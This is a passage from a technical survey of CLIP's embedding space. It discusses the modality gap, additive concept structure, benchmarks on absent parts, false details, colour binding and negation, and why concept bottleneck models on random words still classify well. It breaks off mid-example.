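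Starting positions can't be the whole cause of the gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a gap even in an idealised experiment meant to remove all previously proposed causes. It attributes the gap to contrastive training itself and suggests calling it the "contrastive gap". In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) trained two encoders with identical starting weights on pairs of images, each pair being two randomly altered versions of one handwritten digit. The two encoders' average vectors ended up 0.75 apart at a temperature of 0.01 and 0.07 apart at 0.09.

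Their explanation starts from mistakes that the model can't correct. At a low temperature $\tau$, a wrong text that outscores the right one costs approximately

$$\frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{right}}}{\tau}.$$

If the model can't reverse the order of the scores, it can still lower the loss by making them all more alike. It does this by packing the text vectors into a tight cluster some distance from the image vectors.

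Researchers also disagree about whether the gap depends on the number of dimensions that the embeddings use. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that there is no gap at the lowest possible loss, even if each kind of embedding has to stay in a cone. In their theory, a gap remains if images and texts occupy different subspaces with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and they take this to be the true cause. Chowers and colleagues disagree, because their simulations produced a gap from clusters that spread equally in all directions. However, they describe where training actually stops, which can be an arrangement with a gap and almost no loss, while Yi and colleagues describe the best possible arrangement.

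### What captions leave out

Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap between image and text vectors mainly to an information imbalance in the data, meaning that a photograph contains far more than its caption mentions. The image encoder receives only the photograph, so its embedding can't depend on which details the caption includes.

This limits how close an image can come to its caption. Suppose a photograph is equally likely to have either of two captions, whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.2 with each other. The best place for the image is halfway between them, where its cosine with each is $\sqrt{(1+0.2)/2} \approx 0.77$. With more possible captions, the limit falls further. When training can't pull matching pairs any closer, it can still lower the loss by pushing non-matching pairs apart. Those pairs each contain an image and a text, so Schrodi and colleagues argue that this pushes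 images as a group away from texts as a group.

They tested this with images of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness, swelling and fractures. Every caption named the digit, and the researchers varied how many of these five attributes it also named, while leaving the images unchanged. The gap shrank as the captions named more attributes. When the captions named all five, training closed even a large initial gap, which is evidence against random initialisation as the main cause.

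They also trained three models on about 9 million real image–text pairs, one with the full captions, one with half of each caption and one with a quarter. Fuller captions again gave a smaller gap. They then repeated the idealised experiment from *It's Not a Modality Gap*, in which two encoders receive identical images, but gave both encoders the same starting weights. The two encoders' average vectors ended up 0.058 apart. When one encoder received a random crop of the image half of the time, the distance rose to 0.265.

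These results fit the temperature explanation better than the dispute suggests. Mager and colleagues' explanation requires mistakes that the model can't correct, and incomplete captions produce them because nobody can tell from a photograph which of two accurate captions belongs to it. Their digit experiment doesn't rule out information imbalance, since each altered version of a digit lacked something that the other contained. Schrodi and colleagues found a direct connection between the two factors when they took a model trained on full captions and continued training it on quarter captions. The gap widened more when they fixed the temperature than when the model could adjust it, but the model's predictions ended up about equally uncertain in both cases. The gap therefore seems to be one way CLIP represents uncertainty about what an image's caption will contain.

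Information imbalance also affects what the image encoder represents. An encoder that can't match everything matches images to captions best by representing what captions usually name, which for photographs is mostly objects. Schrodi and colleagues measure this object bias by calculating how much more similar the embeddings of two images are when the images show the same object than when they show different ones, then subtracting the corresponding figure for attributes. By this measure, most of the models they examined were biased toward objects, although those with more training data were less biased.

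The bias towards objects comes from how likely a caption is to name something that the picture shows, which is the $p(t \mid x)$ in the formula for the ideal score. Word frequency doesn't explain it, since attribute words are more frequent than object words in the captions of LAION-2B, a larger relative of LAION-400M. In the digit experiments, Schrodi and colleagues trained five models, each on captions that always named a different factor, such as colour or thickness, and each model became biased towards its own factor. As they expected, the bias was stronger in the image encoder than in the text encoder. The text encoder can record the whole caption, because whatever the caption mentions is probably in the picture.

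Concept dictionaries contain many attributes, such as "striped" or "long beak", that people seldom write in captions. Across the 98 models, Schrodi and colleagues found no clear relation between object bias and accuracy at recognising attributes, although object bias is a reason to expect image embeddings to represent even clearly visible attributes of this kind more weakly. Models that were better with objects were generally better with attributes too, so low object bias does not guarantee that a model handles attributes well.

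### Does closing the gap help?

Among the same 98 models, those with a larger gap tended to perform slightly better. Schrodi and colleagues attribute this to other differences between the models, since model size and embedding size mattered more. When they compared only models trained on the same data, those with a smaller gap tended to perform better in seven of ten comparisons, but few of these results were statistically significant.

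Changing the gap in a trained model is a more direct test, but the results conflict. Liang and colleagues found that widening it sometimes improved zero-shot accuracy. Schrodi and colleagues closed it by zeroing the coordinates that separate images from texts, one after another, but accuracy fell sharply and only partly recovered. They suspect that images and texts are arranged differently within their regions, so moving one region onto the other doesn't bring matching items together. To check, they averaged the embeddings for each class in several datasets and ranked each class's neighbours, once among the images and once among the texts. In most cases, about half of all pairs of neighbours were in opposite order in the two rankings, as would be expected if the rankings were random. However, this measure weights distant and close classes equally, so the nearest neighbours may still agree.

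Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, moved images and texts towards each other in small steps on ten datasets. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, as more and more predictions went to a few classes. The reason is visible in the formula for the score. If we subtract a fixed vector $m$ from an image embedding $v$, the score for class $c$ becomes

$$(v - m)\cdot t_c = v \cdot t_c - m \cdot t_c.$$

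The last term doesn't depend on the image. It leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged if it is the same for all of them, but otherwise it raises some classes relative to others in every image. Sato and colleagues used the gap vector to calculate which classes should gain, and these were largely the classes that received the extra predictions, with an average rank correlation of 0.80.

Chowers and colleagues avoid this problem by removing from the gap vector every component along which the class texts differ. Moving the texts along the rest of the vector changes all the scores for an image by the same amount, so accuracy stays the same, but predictions become more stable. When images lie far from the texts, a slight change in the texts' embeddings tilts the boundary between two classes and puts many images on the other side. With the gap closed, fewer predictions changed when they added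 random noise or stored the embeddings with less precision. Accuracy on questions with reworded answers also improved.

The disagreement is therefore partly about what "closing the gap" means. A shift that treats all texts alike keeps their order and makes it more stable, while a shift along the raw gap vector also favours some texts over others. Retraining can also narrow the gap. Mager and colleagues continued training CLIP on COCO with a loss in which a few of the wrong candidates came from the same modality. The distance between the average image and text vectors was 0.12, against 0.88 with the ordinary loss, and ImageNet accuracy was 54.0% instead of 51.9%. Raising the temperature to 0.7 closed the gap almost completely, but accuracy was only 15.5%, so a small gap is no evidence that a model's scores are good.

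### Concepts combine roughly by addition

Within each region, embeddings have a structure that many explanation methods rely on: the vector for a combination of concepts is roughly the sum of a vector for each. The formula for the ideal score gives a reason to expect this. Take a caption that mentions both $a$ and $b$, and suppose that, for a given image, mentioning one doesn't change the chance of mentioning the other. Then

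$$\log\frac{p(a,b \mid x)}{p(a,b)} = \log\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(a)} + \log\frac{p(b \mid x)}{p(b)} - \text{PMI}(a,b).$$

The last term is the same for all images, so the ideal score for the combination is the sum of the two separate scores plus a constant. If the combination's text vector is the sum of the two separate text vectors, its score with any image is also the sum of their scores. CLIP rescales every vector to length 1, which makes the match less exact.

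*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) looks for this structure in CLIP's text embeddings. It uses phrases for all combinations of some attributes and objects. The "ideal word" for red is the average embedding of the phrases that contain "red", minus the average embedding of all the phrases. Adding the ideal words for "red" and "car" to the overall average approximates the embedding of "red car" well. Schrodi and colleagues tested ideal words on photographs with labels for 245 objects and 115 attributes. Using CLIP, they identified 46.9% of the objects and 19.7% of the attributes with ideal words, compared with 44.7% and 18.7% with the embeddings of the actual words.

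Image embeddings also combine roughly linearly. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports that the embedding of two pictures on one canvas is close to the average of their separate embeddings. *SMIC* (2024) uses an image generator to turn sums and differences of image embeddings into pictures, and finds that concepts appear or disappear gradually as their vectors are added or subtracted. It also finds failures, which it attributes to concepts that never appeared together in CLIP's training data.

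If the scores for the words in a phrase are added together, the total can be high even when only one word fits the picture. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) makes heat maps of the parts of a picture that raise the score for a word or phrase. Adding the maps for the single words reproduced the phrase's map better than multiplying them did, even when one of the words didn't fit the picture. A picture of a brown horse can therefore score fairly high for "white horse" just because it shows a horse. The same error can occur with other multi-word concepts, such as "red beak".

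A plain sum also doesn't record which attribute belongs to which object. The vectors for "red", "cube", "blue" and "sphere" add up to the same vector whether the cube or the sphere is red. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues more generally that no arrangement of unit vectors compared by cosine can correctly represent objects, their attributes and the relations between them all at once.

If image and text vectors are both sums, we can ask whether they are sums of the same parts. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) studied this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large set of directions and rebuild each embedding as a weighted sum of only a few of them. The researchers applied them to CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and Apple's AIMv2, using 600,000 embeddings of COCO photographs and captions.

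In all four models, nearly all the weight went to directions that the autoencoder used almost only for images or almost only for texts. Yet many directions are nearly perpendicular to the difference between image and text embeddings, and an embedding's coordinate along such a direction hardly helps to tell whether it belongs to an image or a text. Papadimitriou and colleagues explain that the autoencoder keeps only the strongest directions for each input, so a direction that is slightly but consistently stronger for images can end up being used for images alone.

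Image directions and text directions are related in pairs. For example, one direction for photographs of surfboards points much the same way as several directions for captions about surfing, and they tend to be active for matching photographs and captions. CLIP's embeddings of a surfboard photograph and the word "surfboard" are therefore related even though they have no identical part. Describing an image embedding with word embeddings is more like translating it than listing its components.

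The directions an autoencoder uses most are the most likely to reappear when it is retrained. When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, the average similarity between runs was only 0.16 across all 4,096 directions. It was 0.92 for the 512 directions with the most weight, which carried about 99% of the total. Rare directions could still have a clear meaning, such as yaks, but another run might not find them.

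### Comparing the scores of different words

Explanations usually rank words by their scores for one image, which assumes that the scores are on the same scale. The gap gives a reason to doubt this. Splitting the image embedding into the average image and the rest gives

$$v \cdot t = \mu_{\text{img}} \cdot t + (v - \mu_{\text{img}})\cdot t.$$

The first term is the word's average score over all images. It says nothing about the picture in question, and it differs from word to word. The following invented scores for a photograph of a harbour show the effect:

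| Word | Score for this photo | Average over all photos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "photo" | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| "boat" | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| "marina" | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The raw scores rank "photo" first and "marina" last, but subtracting each word's average score reverses the order. A raw score of 0.25 for "boat" and 0.24 for "marina" therefore doesn't establish which word is more specific to the picture. Comparing one word's scores across several images avoids this problem, because the word's average is the same for every image and cancels out.

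Many methods, including SpLiCE, therefore centre the embeddings. They subtract the average image from every image and the average text from every text, then rescale the results to length 1. Centring changes the order of the words in two ways. Subtracting the average image removes each word's average score, as in the table. Subtracting the average text and rescaling then divides each word's score by its distance from the average text, which increases the scores of words close to that average.

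Sharma and Saxena measured how such changes affect classification. They subtracted only the part of the average image that lies along the main gap direction, which amounts to adding a fixed bonus or penalty to each class name's score. This changed 27% of predictions. Accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, because 7.8% of the images went from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right. The remaining changes, about half of the total, replaced one wrong class with another, which doesn't affect accuracy. Fully centring both images and texts raised accuracy by 2.5 points.

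Full centring is a reasonable default because it improves accuracy, but the centred order is not necessarily correct. In the invented collection of harbour photographs, a perfect model's score for "boat" averages −0.50 over all 10,000 pictures, ignoring the constant. A word that is equally common in all captions scores 0 everywhere. Subtracting the averages therefore raises "boat" by 0.50 relative to that word, even though the original scores already gave the exact frequency ratios. A centred score measures how far the logarithm of a word's frequency ratio is above that word's average.

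That average also depends on which pictures are used. If a researcher uses only harbour photographs, "harbour" has a high average score and drops down the list, even though every photograph shows a harbour.

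## How often does a concept that is absent from an image score as high as one that is present?

An absent part of an object, such as a cat's tail, scores as high as a present one about half the time, which is what chance would give. CLIP does better with whole objects, although the result depends on the comparison. It usually scores a true caption above one that replaces a correct object with a wrong one. But adding a false detail to a short true description raises the score more often than it lowers it.

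### Parts that are out of view

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested the kind of concepts that bottlenecks use. They chose a class, a part that belongs to it, and a second class without that part, such as "tiger cat", "tail" and "gondola". They then had three sets of photographs: tiger cats with the tail in view, tiger cats with no tail in view, and gondolas. Only the first set should score high for "tail" if the score depends on a tail being visible, but both sets of cats should score high if it depends on showing an animal that has a tail.

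They used nine or ten such triplets from each of three collections. MonumAI contains 908 photographs of monuments in four architectural styles, with concepts such as "pointed arch". CUB covers 200 species of birds, with concepts such as "black wingtips". For ImageNet, they took the locations of parts from an additional dataset, PartImageNet++. The average scores were:

| Collection | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
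|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the set without the part had a higher average than the set with it. Chance would give 0.50.

These scores depend far more on the class than on whether the part is visible. With CLIP's scaling factor $\gamma$ at 100, we can convert the differences between them directly into odds. Suppose CLIP had to choose which of two ImageNet photographs matches the name of a part, and each photograph had the average score for its set. The difference of 0.17 between a photograph with the part and one of the same class without it gives odds of $e^{0.17}$, or about 1.2 to 1. The difference of 4.36 between the same class without the part and the other class gives odds of about 78 to 1. The corresponding odds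 are 1.07 to 1 and 4 to 1 for MonumAI, and 0.97 to 1 and 18 to 1 for CUB.

Kazmierczak and colleagues calculated how often a random photograph containing a part scores higher for that part than a random photograph of the same class without it. This measure, the AUROC, was 0.550 for MonumAI, 0.495 for ImageNet and 0.485 for CUB, so the photograph without the part scored higher in 45% to 52% of pairs.

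Some features of the test may make CLIP look worse than it is. Photographs without the part include more close-ups, which Kazmierczak and colleagues say tend to raise the score. A close-up of a cat's face shows the cat very clearly, which could cancel out a real effect of visible tails. For CUB, the labels came from an object detector, Grounding DINO. When it missed a visible part, the photograph went into the wrong set, which narrows the difference between the sets.

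In ImageNet the two classes were unrelated, so the large difference between them (odds of 78 to 1) mostly reflects how little they resemble each other, as with a gondola and a cat. In CUB both classes were birds, so the odds of 18 to 1 better indicate how strongly a part's name is tied to a particular kind of animal. With only nine or ten triplets per collection, a failure rate of 0.40 is hard to distinguish from 0.50.

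An image can also imply a concept without showing it, as a photograph of the front half of a cat implies a tail. People seldom write "tail" under a photograph of a cat, and if they do so equally often whether or not the tail is visible, even a perfectly trained CLIP would give both kinds of photograph the same score for "tail". Near-chance results therefore show that the raw score is a poor substitute for a human label for whether the tail is visible, but they don't prove that the image encoder has failed to register the tail. CHILI, a correction by the same researchers, recovers a little of this information from inside the encoder.

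### Swapping one object for another

CLIP does much better when a test concerns whole objects and the wrong word competes with a right one. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) proposed the CLIP score for judging machine-written captions, and so checked whether it penalises mistakes. The check used captions from FOIL, a dataset in which one noun phrase of a true caption is replaced with a plausible but wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". Across 32,000 photographs, CLIP gave the true caption the higher score 87.2% of the time. Chance is 50%, and people reach about 92% agreement on a version of the task that shows one caption at a time.

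The result is similar when the text stays the same and the picture changes. *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) paired sentences containing a subject, a verb and an object with one matching photograph and one that differs in a single element. For a sentence about a girl sitting on grass, the wrong photograph might show dogs sitting on grass. CLIP gave the matching photograph the higher score in 86.9% of cases when the subject differed, 88.8% when the object differed and 81.5% when the verb differed.

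This second test resembles a concept bottleneck, where a classifier compares one concept's scores across many images. It also resembles the test with cats' tails, and the contrast between 89% and about 50% suggests that CLIP is much better at detecting a missing object than a missing part. But the photographs in Castro and colleagues' test had something else in place of the missing object, so they differed by more than its absence.

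CLIP usually scores the matching photograph in a pair higher, but its scores don't provide a reliable threshold for deciding whether a concept is present. When Castro and colleagues pooled the scores for all sentences, those for matching and non-matching photographs overlapped heavily. Concrete words that applied to both photographs raised both scores, but raised the non-matching photograph's score more. A score that is high for one sentence can therefore be low for another, so using a fixed threshold to mark concepts as present will cause errors that don't appear in tests with pairs.

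### Adding something false

A swap test compares a right word with a wrong one, but an explanation can list both. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (Kargi, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tests the effect of adding a false detail to a true description. It compares a short phrase that fits the photograph, such as "log", with a longer one, such as "log and zebras". A language model produced the false details by changing real ones from the photograph's caption, and the researchers checked all 1,437 comparisons by hand.

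In 509 comparisons on COCO photographs between a short true phrase and the same phrase with a false detail added, CLIP scored the true phrase higher only 34.0% of the time. The figure was 40.2% when the false detail was a wrong object or attribute, and 27.8% when it was a wrong relation, such as "away from" in place of "near". Results were similar when a different language model wrote the false details (28.6% overall) and when the photographs came from another collection (36.1%).

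The false phrase was always the longer one, so this result doesn't show that "zebras" scores high for a picture without zebras. CLIP was trained mainly on full sentences, and Castro and colleagues found that six-word texts paired with the wrong picture often score as high as three-word texts paired with the right one. Kargi and colleagues therefore added a true extension of each phrase and counted how often CLIP ranked the true extension first, the short phrase second and the false extension last. It did so in 18.9% of the COCO cases, compared with the 16.7% expected from random ordering.

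Hessel et al. and Kargi et al. both used CLIP ViT-B/32, so the drop from 87% to 34% doesn't come from using different models. Swapping a noun removes a word that fits the picture and barely changes the phrase's length, while adding one leaves the original words in place and makes the phrase closer in form to CLIP's training captions.

### One true caption among 28

*Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) introduces OHD-Caps, a benchmark of 1,500 photographs, a third each from COCO, Flickr30K and NoCaps. Each photograph has one true caption and 27 altered ones. Liu and colleagues used a segmentation model to list the objects in each photograph, then picked nine objects that it didn't contain: three at random, three that are common in the whole dataset, and three that often appear together with the objects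 in the photograph. GPT-4 added every combination of one, two or three objects from the same group to the true caption, which gives seven captions per group and 21 in total. For the other six, it removed one or two objects that the photograph does contain, or changed another detail if the caption didn't mention them.

CLIP succeeds on a photograph only if the true caption scores higher than all 27 others, so guessing would succeed on 3.6% of photographs. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model succeeded on 19.0% and the smaller ViT-B/32 on 14.3%. The larger model's accuracy was 22% to 23% on COCO and Flickr30K but 12.0% on NoCaps, where Liu and colleagues chose photographs of objects outside COCO's categories.

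CLIP is counted as correct only when the true caption outscores all 27 altered ones, so an accuracy of 19% doesn't mean that an absent object outscores a present one 81% of the time. If the true caption outscored each altered one independently with a probability of 94%, it would outscore all 27 in about 19% of cases. The altered captions for a photograph share objects, so CLIP's mistakes are probably correlated, which would make the real rate for a single comparison lower than 94%. The benchmark also counts a choice as wrong if the caption only leaves something out, even though that caption may be true.

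The overall accuracy combines all three groups, so it also doesn't show whether objects that usually accompany the scene cause more errors than random ones. OHD-Caps is therefore good evidence that CLIP often fails to pick the correct caption, but weaker evidence that association is the reason.

### Scoring the nouns separately

Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, argue that much of the failure on OHD-Caps comes from how people use the score, since the image embedding already contains most of the necessary information. They replace the caption's score with an average. If $S(s)$ is the CLIP score of the caption $s$, and $n_1, \dots, n_N$ are its nouns, the new score is

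$$F(s) = \frac{S(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} S(n_i)}{N+1}.$$

An example with invented cosines shows why this can help. Suppose the true caption "a woman playing tennis" scores 0.26, "woman" 0.22 and "tennis" 0.24. Adding a chair that isn't in the photograph raises the caption's score to 0.27, so ordinary scoring ranks the false caption higher. But "chair" alone scores 0.17. Averaging each caption's score with the scores of its concepts gives 0.240 for the true caption and 0.225 for the false one, which reverses the order.

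Without further training, this change raised the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model on OHD-Caps from 22.6% to 62.2% on both COCO and Flickr30K, and from 12.4% to 46.6% on NoCaps. Models that Oh and Hwang trained on examples like those in the benchmark did better, at 84% to 89%.

Part of the improvement may come from a bias against extra nouns. If single nouns generally score lower than sentences, any extra noun would pull down the average, whether or not the object is in the image. Most of the altered captions in OHD-Caps have extra nouns, so this bias would often pick the true caption without detecting which objects are present. It can't explain the whole improvement, because the true caption also had to beat captions with objects removed, which the bias would favour.

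This is encouraging for explanations, because most concept dictionaries consist of single words or short phrases. Averaging in the scores of individual nouns would not have helped if nouns for absent objects scored as high as nouns for visible ones. A false detail can raise a long caption's score even though the word for that detail scores low by itself.

### Purple lemons

Short phrases that combine a thing with a property cause a different problem. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) made 494 images by placing pictures of two different fruits or vegetables side by side on a white background. They asked CLIP for the colour of one of the two by comparing five texts of the form "In this picture, the color of the lemon is purple". They then repeated the test with generated pictures of fruit and vegetables in unusual colours, such as a red lemon.

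| Picture | Correct colour | Colour of the other object |
|---|---|---|
| One object, natural colour | 92.9% | – |
| Two objects, natural colours | 1.1% | 93.2% |
| Two objects, unusual colours | 43.6% | 51.7% |

With natural colours, CLIP almost always chose the wrong colour. If it had only confused which colour belongs to which object, it would have chosen the right and wrong colours about equally often, as it did with unusual colours. Yamada and colleagues call this concept association bias. Their explanation is that "lemon" already implies yellow, so adding "yellow" improves the match very little, whereas adding "purple" accounts for the aubergine, which the text otherwise leaves out.

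The geometry of the shared space offers a way for this to happen. If the embedding of a phrase is roughly the sum of its words' embeddings, rescaled to length 1, its score for an image $v$ is

$$\frac{v\cdot t_{\text{lemon}} + v\cdot t_{\text{colour}}}{\lVert t_{\text{lemon}} + t_{\text{colour}}\rVert}.$$

The more alike two word embeddings are, the longer their sum, and dividing by that length lowers the score more. Suppose "lemon", "yellow" and "purple" each score 0.25 for the picture, and "lemon" has a cosine of 0.9 with "yellow" but 0.7 with "purple". Then "yellow lemon" scores 0.256 and "purple lemon" 0.271, which at $\gamma = 100$ favours "purple lemon" by about 4 to 1. These numbers are invented, and the real prompts were full sentences. The PMI formula for combined concepts has a similar effect, because it subtracts more for words that often occur together.

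The picture does contain purple, so a dictionary that lists "purple" and "lemon" as separate concepts would describe it correctly, but one that lists "purple lemon" would not. Many bird concepts also combine a color with a body part, such as "yellowish belly" and "black wingtips" in the CUB test, so a bird with a black back could score higher on "black wingtips" even if its wingtips aren't black.

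The bias also affects object parts and ordinary photographs. Yamada and colleagues found it in 356 computer-generated scenes with two objects, where CLIP had to choose a part for one of them, such as clothes for a person or leaves for a plant. They also examined 100 of CLIP's wrong answers to questions about colours in ordinary photographs, and judged that roughly half were due to the bias.

The training objective seems to matter more than the size of the model. Across nine versions of CLIP, the correct colour scored highest between 1% and 12% of the time. OFA, a model that learned only by generating text, gave the correct colour in 85.5% of cases and the other object's colour in 7.8%. BLIP-2 combines several objectives. Its contrastive part, which works like CLIP, was correct in 13.8% of cases, and the part that processes image and text jointly was correct in 33.0%. These models also differ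 in other ways, but the results fit the idea that comparing two finished embeddings makes it hard to track which property belongs to which object.

### "No dog"

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLIP gives "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same embedding. Comparing their scores therefore doesn't work as a test for whether a dog is missing from an image. The paper's benchmark, NegBench, includes questions with four possible captions for a picture. On photographs from VOC2007, a collection with 20 kinds of objects, CLIP chose the right caption 82% of the time when that caption named something present, as in "This image includes a dog", but only 3% of the time when it stated that something was missing.

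Guessing would give 25%, so CLIP's 3% reflects a systematic error. Some of the wrong captions were denials of a visible object, such as "This image does not include a dog" for a picture of a dog, and most models often chose these. We would expect this from a model that ignores "not" and gives the highest score to the caption whose nouns fit best. The low score is therefore indirect evidence that CLIP can tell visible objects from absent ones, even when the absent ones commonly appear with what the picture shows, as they did in this test.

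People have little reason to list what a photograph lacks, so captions rarely contain negation and a model can learn little about it from them. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that at most 0.7% of training captions contain a negation. According to *Know "No" Better* (2025), the captions that do contain one often don't match the image.

Search tests can understate the problem. When Alhamoud and colleagues added a statement about a missing object to each COCO caption, the share of searches with the right photograph among the top five fell only from 54.8% to 48.0%. The rest of the caption still described the photograph, so CLIP could find it without understanding the negation. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that search results can't reliably show whether a model understands negation. They suggest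 having a multimodal language model check whether the retrieved pictures fit the query.

Tests of negation also differ in what they negate. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) distinguishes two benchmarks. Captions in CC-Neg negate objects that are in the image, so the negated phrase is false and should score low. Those in NegRefCOCOg negate things that are not in the image, so the phrase is true and should score high, as a concept such as "no tail" would need to in an explanation.

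Training on suitable captions helps to some extent. Alhamoud and colleagues generated tens of millions of captions with negations and fine-tuned CLIP on them, which raised its accuracy on the COCO questions from 39.2% to 54.4%. An earlier model, ConCLIP, was trained on negated captions that all followed one template. It separated negated captions from ordinary ones but gave "no dog" and "no cat" almost the same embedding. Sammani and colleagues instead find a direction in CLIP's space that corresponds to negation and shift embeddings along it, without fine-tuning. Explanation methods that use CLIP unchanged lack these improvements, so adding "no tail" to the concept dictionary would not reveal that a tail is missing.

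### Which results hold for newer encoders?

Researchers have repeated the OHD-Caps test most widely. Liu and colleagues ran it on many successors of CLIP, including these models of similar design:

| Encoder | Accuracy on OHD-Caps |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 19.0% |
| MetaCLIP L/14 | 27.5% |
| EVA-02 CLIP L/14 | 30.6% |
| DFN2B CLIP L/14 | 32.9% |
| SigLIP L/16 | 39.2% |

MetaCLIP and DFN2B CLIP were trained on more carefully selected data, and SigLIP was trained with the yes-or-no loss. All three did better than OpenAI's model, but even the best version of SigLIP failed on about 60% of the photographs. BLIP-2 reached 48.7% with its component that processes image and text jointly.

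In Alhamoud and colleagues' multiple-choice test of negation, neither larger versions of CLIP nor the newer SigLIP and AIMv2 outperformed the basic CLIP models. Medical models also had trouble with negation. BioMedCLIP and CONCH can compare an X-ray with the names of two conditions, but their accuracy dropped by 15.8% and 33.2%, respectively, when they had to choose between "shows" and "does not show" a single condition.

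The results that matter most to concept bottlenecks have been tested on fewer models. Kazmierczak and colleagues measured parts only with CLIP, and Oh and Hwang tested their noun-level score only with OpenAI's ViT-L/14, so it is uncertain whether SigLIP 2 or Perception Encoder would separate cats with visible tails from cats without them. There is some reason to doubt it, since both models scored close to chance on the *Clipstral* test of small details.

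## Why can a concept bottleneck built on random words classify images well?

A concept bottleneck can classify images well with random words because the scores for enough words, whatever their meanings, preserve nearly all the information in the image's vector. The final classifier learns from labelled images which combinations of scores go with each class, and its training doesn't require the words to describe what the images show. A bottleneck can therefore come close to the accuracy of an ordinary classifier even if it uses scores like CLIP's score for "tail", which hardly depends on whether a tail is visible.

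### How researchers build a bottleneck from CLIP

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the network learned to score each concept from human labels. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start instead from a finished network, the backbone, which turns an image $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ of $d$ numbers. They give each concept a vector $t_k$ in the same space and compute its score as

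$$s_k(x) = \frac{f(x)\cdot t_k}{\lVert t_k\rVert^2}.$$

If the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, $t_k$ can be CLIP's text embedding of the concept's name. The denominator is then 1, and $s_k$ is the CLIP score. The concept names come from ConceptNet, a public database of statements such as "a cat has whiskers". A linear classifier predicts the class from the scores. A penalty on its weights pushes many of them to zero, which keeps the explanations short.

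ConceptNet covers specialised subjects poorly, so *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model to generate concepts. In its method, LaBo, GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, and a second model splits them into phrases. After removing the class names, LaBo picks 50 phrases per class, favouring those that CLIP associates with only a few classes and that differ from one another. For 200 species of birds, this gives 10,000 concepts. Averaged over 11 datasets, LaBo reached 85.7% accuracy when trained on all the labelled images. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained directly on the image embeddings, reached 87.4%.

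Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, extended the approach to backbones that have no text encoder. They ask GPT-3 for each class's most important features, its broader categories and the things most commonly seen around it, so some of their concepts name surroundings on purpose. They discard long phrases, near-synonyms and concepts for which no training image gets a high CLIP score. CLIP then scores every training image $x_i$ on every remaining concept:

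$$P_{ik} = E_I(x_i)\cdot E_T(t_k),$$

where $E_I$ and $E_T$ are its image and text encoders, and $t_k$ is now the concept's text. Next, they train a matrix $W_c$ so that the $k$-th entry of $W_c f(x)$ rises and falls across the images in the same way as column $k$ of $P$. They standardise both sets of values and cube them before comparing them, which gives most influence to the images with extreme scores. They then drop any concept that $W_c$ reproduces badly. The last step is a linear classifier with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. On ImageNet, the result was a bottleneck with 4,505 concepts and 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the unmodified backbone.

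In all of these methods, the outputs for the classes have the form

$$W_f\, W_c\, f(x) + b,$$

where $W_c$ turns the image vector into concept scores, $W_f$ turns the scores into class outputs, and $b$ is a constant for each class. In LaBo, and in the post-hoc method with CLIP concepts, the rows of $W_c$ are the text embeddings themselves. In the label-free method, the text embeddings only supply the targets for training $W_c$.

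### Two linear layers make one

Multiplying the two matrices gives a single matrix $W = W_f W_c$, with one row per class and $d$ columns, so the bottleneck makes the same predictions as an ordinary linear classifier on the image vector. Standardising the concept scores doesn't change this, since it only rescales each score and adds a constant. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem.

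The concept list can still matter, because each row of $W$ is a weighted sum of concept vectors. If all the concept vectors lay in one plane, the rows of $W$ would lie in it too. But if the concept vectors span the whole space, which takes at least $d$ of them, every $W$ is possible. The image vector can then be computed from the scores $s = W_c f(x)$:

$$f(x) = (W_c^\top W_c)^{-1} W_c^\top s.$$

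The bottleneck can also reproduce any linear probe with weights $W$ exactly, by setting $W_f = W (W_c^\top W_c)^{-1} W_c^\top$. This only requires the concept vectors to span the embedding space, whatever the concepts mean.

To see how the recovery works, suppose image vectors have only two numbers, the first larger for cats and the second larger for dogs. The concept dictionary contains only two words, "magistrate" with the invented embedding (0.8, 0.6) and "edict" with (0.6, 0.8).

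| | Image vector | "magistrate" | "edict" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a cat | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.936 | 0.800 | 0.136 |
| Photo of a dog | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.800 | 0.936 | −0.136 |

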